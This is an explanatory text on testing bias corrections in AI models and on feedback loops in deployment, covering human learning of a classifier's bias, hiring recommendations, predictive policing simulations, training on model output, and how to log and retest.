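A developer who tests a correction on the cases used to build it will nearly always see an improvement. The useful tests introduce a change that was not in those cases. In this invented example, a developer uses a list of first names to remove a gender gap from a hiring model, then runs several kinds of paired tests.

| What differs between the paired applications | Gap before | Gap after |
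|---|---|---|
| First names from the list | 6 points | 0 points |
| Other first names | 6 points | 1 point |
| Men's and women's sports clubs, with no names | 5 points | 4 points |
| Other first names, with a different employer's advert | 8 points | 3 points |
| Age, which nobody tried to correct | 2 points | 5 points |

The first row shows only that the developer installed the correction properly. The third shows that the correction acts mainly on names, so a woman who mentions her rugby club gets little benefit from it. The last row shows a new problem that would not appear in a report on gender alone.

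The tests should include cases where the correction ought to do nothing. Google's correction, for example, should not have affected images of a soldier from 1943. The tests should also measure whether the model still does its job. A hiring model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups, so the developer should check the overall acceptance rate, which changed by at most 1.8% in Karvonen and Marks's unbiased test settings.

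A handful of examples isn't enough to show that correcting a model's bias did no damage to its other outputs. *HoloFair* (2026), which tunes an image generator to reduce bias, reports from five prompts that pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a park and a café, looked as good as before. If the tuning had spoiled the pictures for 45% of such prompts, five chosen at random would still all come out well about one time in 20. With 300 random prompts and no failures, the developer could say with the same confidence that the tuning spoils at most about 1%.

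Even a good set of new cases becomes a weaker test with repeated use, because a developer who keeps adjusting the correction until it passes has in effect tuned it to those cases. Someone outside the team should choose a final set of names, adverts and indirect cues, and hand it over only when the developer has finished making changes.

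## Monitoring a model in use and retraining it

A model that was fair enough at release can later contribute to a growing bias. The people who use it may start to judge as it does, and its outputs, or the decisions based on them, may end up in the training data for the next version. Both are feedback loops, in which a system's results become part of its inputs. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Many people attribute the error to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu.

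### When people learn a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers labelled 65% of new groups "sad".

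Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their mind. Before they used the classifier, they answered "sad" 50% of the time. By the last of six rounds, 61% of their initial answers were "sad". They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answers to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

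People who worked with human partners showed no such change. Those partners were less biased than the classifier, at 55%, and participants deferred to them less, changing their minds in 11% of disagreements compared with 33% for the classifier. To separate these two causes, the researchers misled two more groups about who their partner was. One group worked with the classifier but was told it was a person, and the other worked with people but was told they were an AI. Both groups reached 55% by the last round, so the classifier's stronger bias and the belief that the partner is an AI both seem to matter.

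The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, then looked at the system's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. When they chose again, they picked a White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

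People absorbed only part of a model's bias, at least over a short period. In a task about moving dots, an algorithm overstated the right answer by 25 percentage points, and people's own estimates rose by about two points after 30 trials and by about five in a longer version. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, so good judgment can spread in the same way. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long these effects last. They demonstrated each half of the feedback loop, but they didn't complete a cycle by training a second classifier on the answers of people who had worked with the first.

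### When recruiters follow a recommendation

Many employers expect a person to catch a model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 Americans, who completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had résumés of similar quality, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. A sensible choice therefore always included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

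The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias. They based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked résumés. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Bias in the recommendations | Recommendations that favoured White candidates | Participants' choices that favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
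| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, participants' choices also departed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that people push back when a bias is unmistakable. Perhaps, though, the same minority resists every time, and its resistance is easier to see when the recommendations all point one way. If one participant in five ignored the recommendations and chose as people did without them, the two severe rows would be 90% and 10%, almost exactly as observed. The moderate rows would be 69% and 31%, about six points from the observed figures, but the study probably had too few scenarios per condition for that difference to rule out this explanation.

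Participants' hiring experience, familiarity with AI and implicit bias made no detectable difference. Those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them less, but the recommendations still swayed them heavily in some conditions. Taking an implicit association test before the task seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13%, though no individual comparison was statistically significant.

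The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so using the recommendation to break a tie was fairly reasonable. A recruiter who can see that one candidate is much better may resist the recommendation more. The study is therefore mainly a warning about close decisions, where a small preference also does the most damage.

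### When patrols produce the records

A model can also influence which events get recorded. Predictive policing software uses past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, a well-known product, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide. It gives each square a long-term crime rate and, for each recent crime, adds an amount that shrinks over time. It then flags the squares with the highest totals.

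Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. A national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but some largely non-White, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White ones, repeating the bias already in the records. To simulate a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then assigned a steadily higher probability to most crime happening in the squares it was already targeting. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong a real one would be.

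*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in one district and a black ball for each in another. Every day someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, but a patrol has the same 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to the red district and find six crimes, and 40 go to the black district and find four. Adding a ball for each crime brings the urn to 66 red and 44 black, which is still 60/40. Chance will shift the split, but further patrols don't tend to move it towards the correct 50/50.

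Ensign and colleagues proved that if the chances differ at all, say 10% and 11%, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. But on average, the count for the 11% district grows only as the other district's count to the power 1.1. Starting from 50 balls each, it would take more than a trillion recorded crimes for that district to reach a 90% share. The change is much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does. With many patrols and a 1% chance that any given ball disappears each day, reaching the same share takes six to seven years.

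Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to its 52.4% share of crime. But reports can be skewed too. In a simulation based on Bogotá, districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their true crime rate (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*).

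Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover, in proportion to how often police visit the district. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to one district and 10 to another, and 10% of patrols in each district find a crime. Officers then find nine crimes in the first district and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the records from the first and 10% from the second leaves an average of 0.9 from each. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols also makes the districts equal (9/0.9 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10) without discarding any records.

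In simulations with the Oakland data, the correction brought PredPol's predictions close to the right split without changing the software. The researchers tested it only on pairs of districts, and they assumed that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop more people per patrol in one district, the correction doesn't remove that bias. It also can't help a district that gets no patrols, since there are no records to reweight. To get those records, a police force would have to send some patrols at random, much as a bank would have to lend to a few applicants it normally refuses.

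### What happened in real cities

Evidence from real deployments doesn't settle how common such loops are. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On each of 510 test days in total, a division's officers were randomly assigned a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic mix of people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two. Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the trial's design is a bigger reason for caution. Both kinds of map covered the same divisions on alternating days, so the analysts would also have had access to any crimes that officers found because of the algorithm. The trial could therefore detect an immediate difference in arrests, but not a loop that built up over months.

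*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a large American jurisdiction where, in November 2019, PredPol changed which crimes it used to make predictions. The software kept calculating squares by the old method without showing them to officers, which provided a comparison group. Patrols in the flagged squares reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. Officers also appeared to record more traffic incidents. Whether a feedback loop raises or lowers later predictions therefore depends on the offence. When a patrol deters a burglary, the data contain one fewer burglary, so the next prediction for that square falls. Stopping more drivers adds records, which would raise the prediction if the software used traffic offences.

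The effects on arrests were unequal. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people, which widened the racial gap, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seemed to rise.

Going back to older methods wouldn't necessarily prevent feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and also found loops in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, so a city can't assume it knows which residents a loop will affect.

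The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted and those it didn't, across more than 5.9 million real predictions. This shows who lived with the extra patrols, but a feedback loop is only one of several possible causes of the differences. Many early programmes have since ended or changed, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), though prediction is now common in everyday police systems.

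### Models trained on earlier models' output

Developers often train models partly on text and pictures from earlier models, either on purpose or because the web is full of them. Suppose women make up 30% of the engineers in the original human data, and each generation of model raises the odds to the power 1.2. That is mild sharpening, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.83. The first model turns odds of 30 to 70 into a share of 27%. If the second model trains only on the first one's output, it starts from 27%, and so on. After *n* generations the odds are

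(30/70)^(1.2ⁿ).

The decline is much smaller if half of each later training set is still human data at 30%.

| Generation | Share of women, trained only on the previous model's output | Share of women, with half human data |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 24% |
| 5 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 22% |

With half human data, the share settles at about 22%, where the effect of the human data balances the sharpening. If only a tenth of the data is human, it settles at about 4%. It also settles at about 4% with half human data if the sharpening is stronger, with a power of 2. A developer therefore can't choose a safe proportion of human data without knowing how much the model sharpens. If a language model selects the training text, the proportion of human data may also be lower than it looks, because such models tend to choose writing like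 their own.

Small groups can disappear even without sharpening. If one in 1,000 outputs mentions a group and the developer keeps 1,000 outputs at random, there is a 37% chance that none of those kept mentions it. A model trained only on those outputs cannot recover the group. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) list this kind of loss, known as model collapse, and bias amplification as separate risks of machine-generated training data.

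A single round of training can show when a bias is likely to grow. Glickman and Sharot trained their face classifier on several sets of labels, each with about 53% marked "sad". When the labels were otherwise correct, the classifier also answered "sad" 53% of the time, so the bias didn't grow. With the participants' inconsistent labels, it answered "sad" 65% of the time, which is equivalent to raising the odds to a power of about 5. With random labels, it could learn only which answer was more common, and it answered "sad" every time. The generations in the table are therefore more likely to resemble real ones when the labels are noisy, as they often are for subjective judgments.

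Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that bias compounds in each new generation of language models, because biased outputs shape people's decisions and those decisions then become training data. Each step is plausible, but they infer the whole loop from separate findings and don't report an experiment that ran it. The gaps between men and women on GAMA-Bench have mostly shrunk across versions, which suggests that other changes to the models can outweigh this effect.

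### What to log

An organisation can find a loop only if it knows which records its own system influenced. For each decision or training example, it should keep:

- the version of the model, the prompt and the settings;
- the model's recommendation and the person's final decision, with the person's own judgment before seeing the recommendation where time allows;
- the chance that the system would select this case, such as the share of patrols sent to a district, which the policing correction requires;
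- whether a person, a model or both wrote the text or label;
- the eventual outcome, marked "unknown" for people the system turned away.

Having people decide a small random share of cases without the model also helps. Comparing these cases with the others will show how far the model's recommendations change decisions, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. But people who use a biased model every day may carry its bias into the cases they decide alone, so some reviewers should be people who don't use the model.

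### How often to repeat the tests

A new paired test is needed after every change to the model, the prompt or the settings, including changes a supplier makes. How often to test between changes should depend on how many people a new bias could harm before the next test. If a gap like the one in the earlier worked test made 3,000 applicants miss an interview each year, all 3,000 could miss one before a yearly test detected the gap, compared with about 250 with monthly tests.

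Frequent tests will produce false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one "significant" result, even if nothing has changed. The sensible response to an alarm is to pause and repeat the test with new applications, which a company can do cheaply if it has kept the previous model running.

### When to stop a retraining run

Before any training, the developer should first compare the new data with the original human data. If women made up 30% of the engineers in the original data and 27% in the new data, the developer should find out why before paying for a run that may reduce their share further.

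After training, the developer needs a limit on bias that was set before the results were known. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose that no new model should be more biased than the last. That is a good minimum, but small increases in bias are hard to measure and can add up. In the first column of the generation table, no model's share of women is more than about four percentage points below the previous one's. The first five models would all pass a rule that allowed a five-point drop per version, even though the share fell from 30% to 11%. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the original human data or the first approved model.

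The limit should apply to the largest increase that the test can't rule out, so that a developer gains nothing from running a test too small to find a problem. Suppose the developer will accept an increase of up to two points in a hiring gap, and the new model's gap is one point wider than the reference model's. If each model gets its own 1,000 pairs of applications, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.4 points at the rates in the earlier worked test. The true increase could be more than four points, so the release should wait. About 11,500 pairs per model would reduce the margin to one point. Fewer are usually needed if both models get the same applications.
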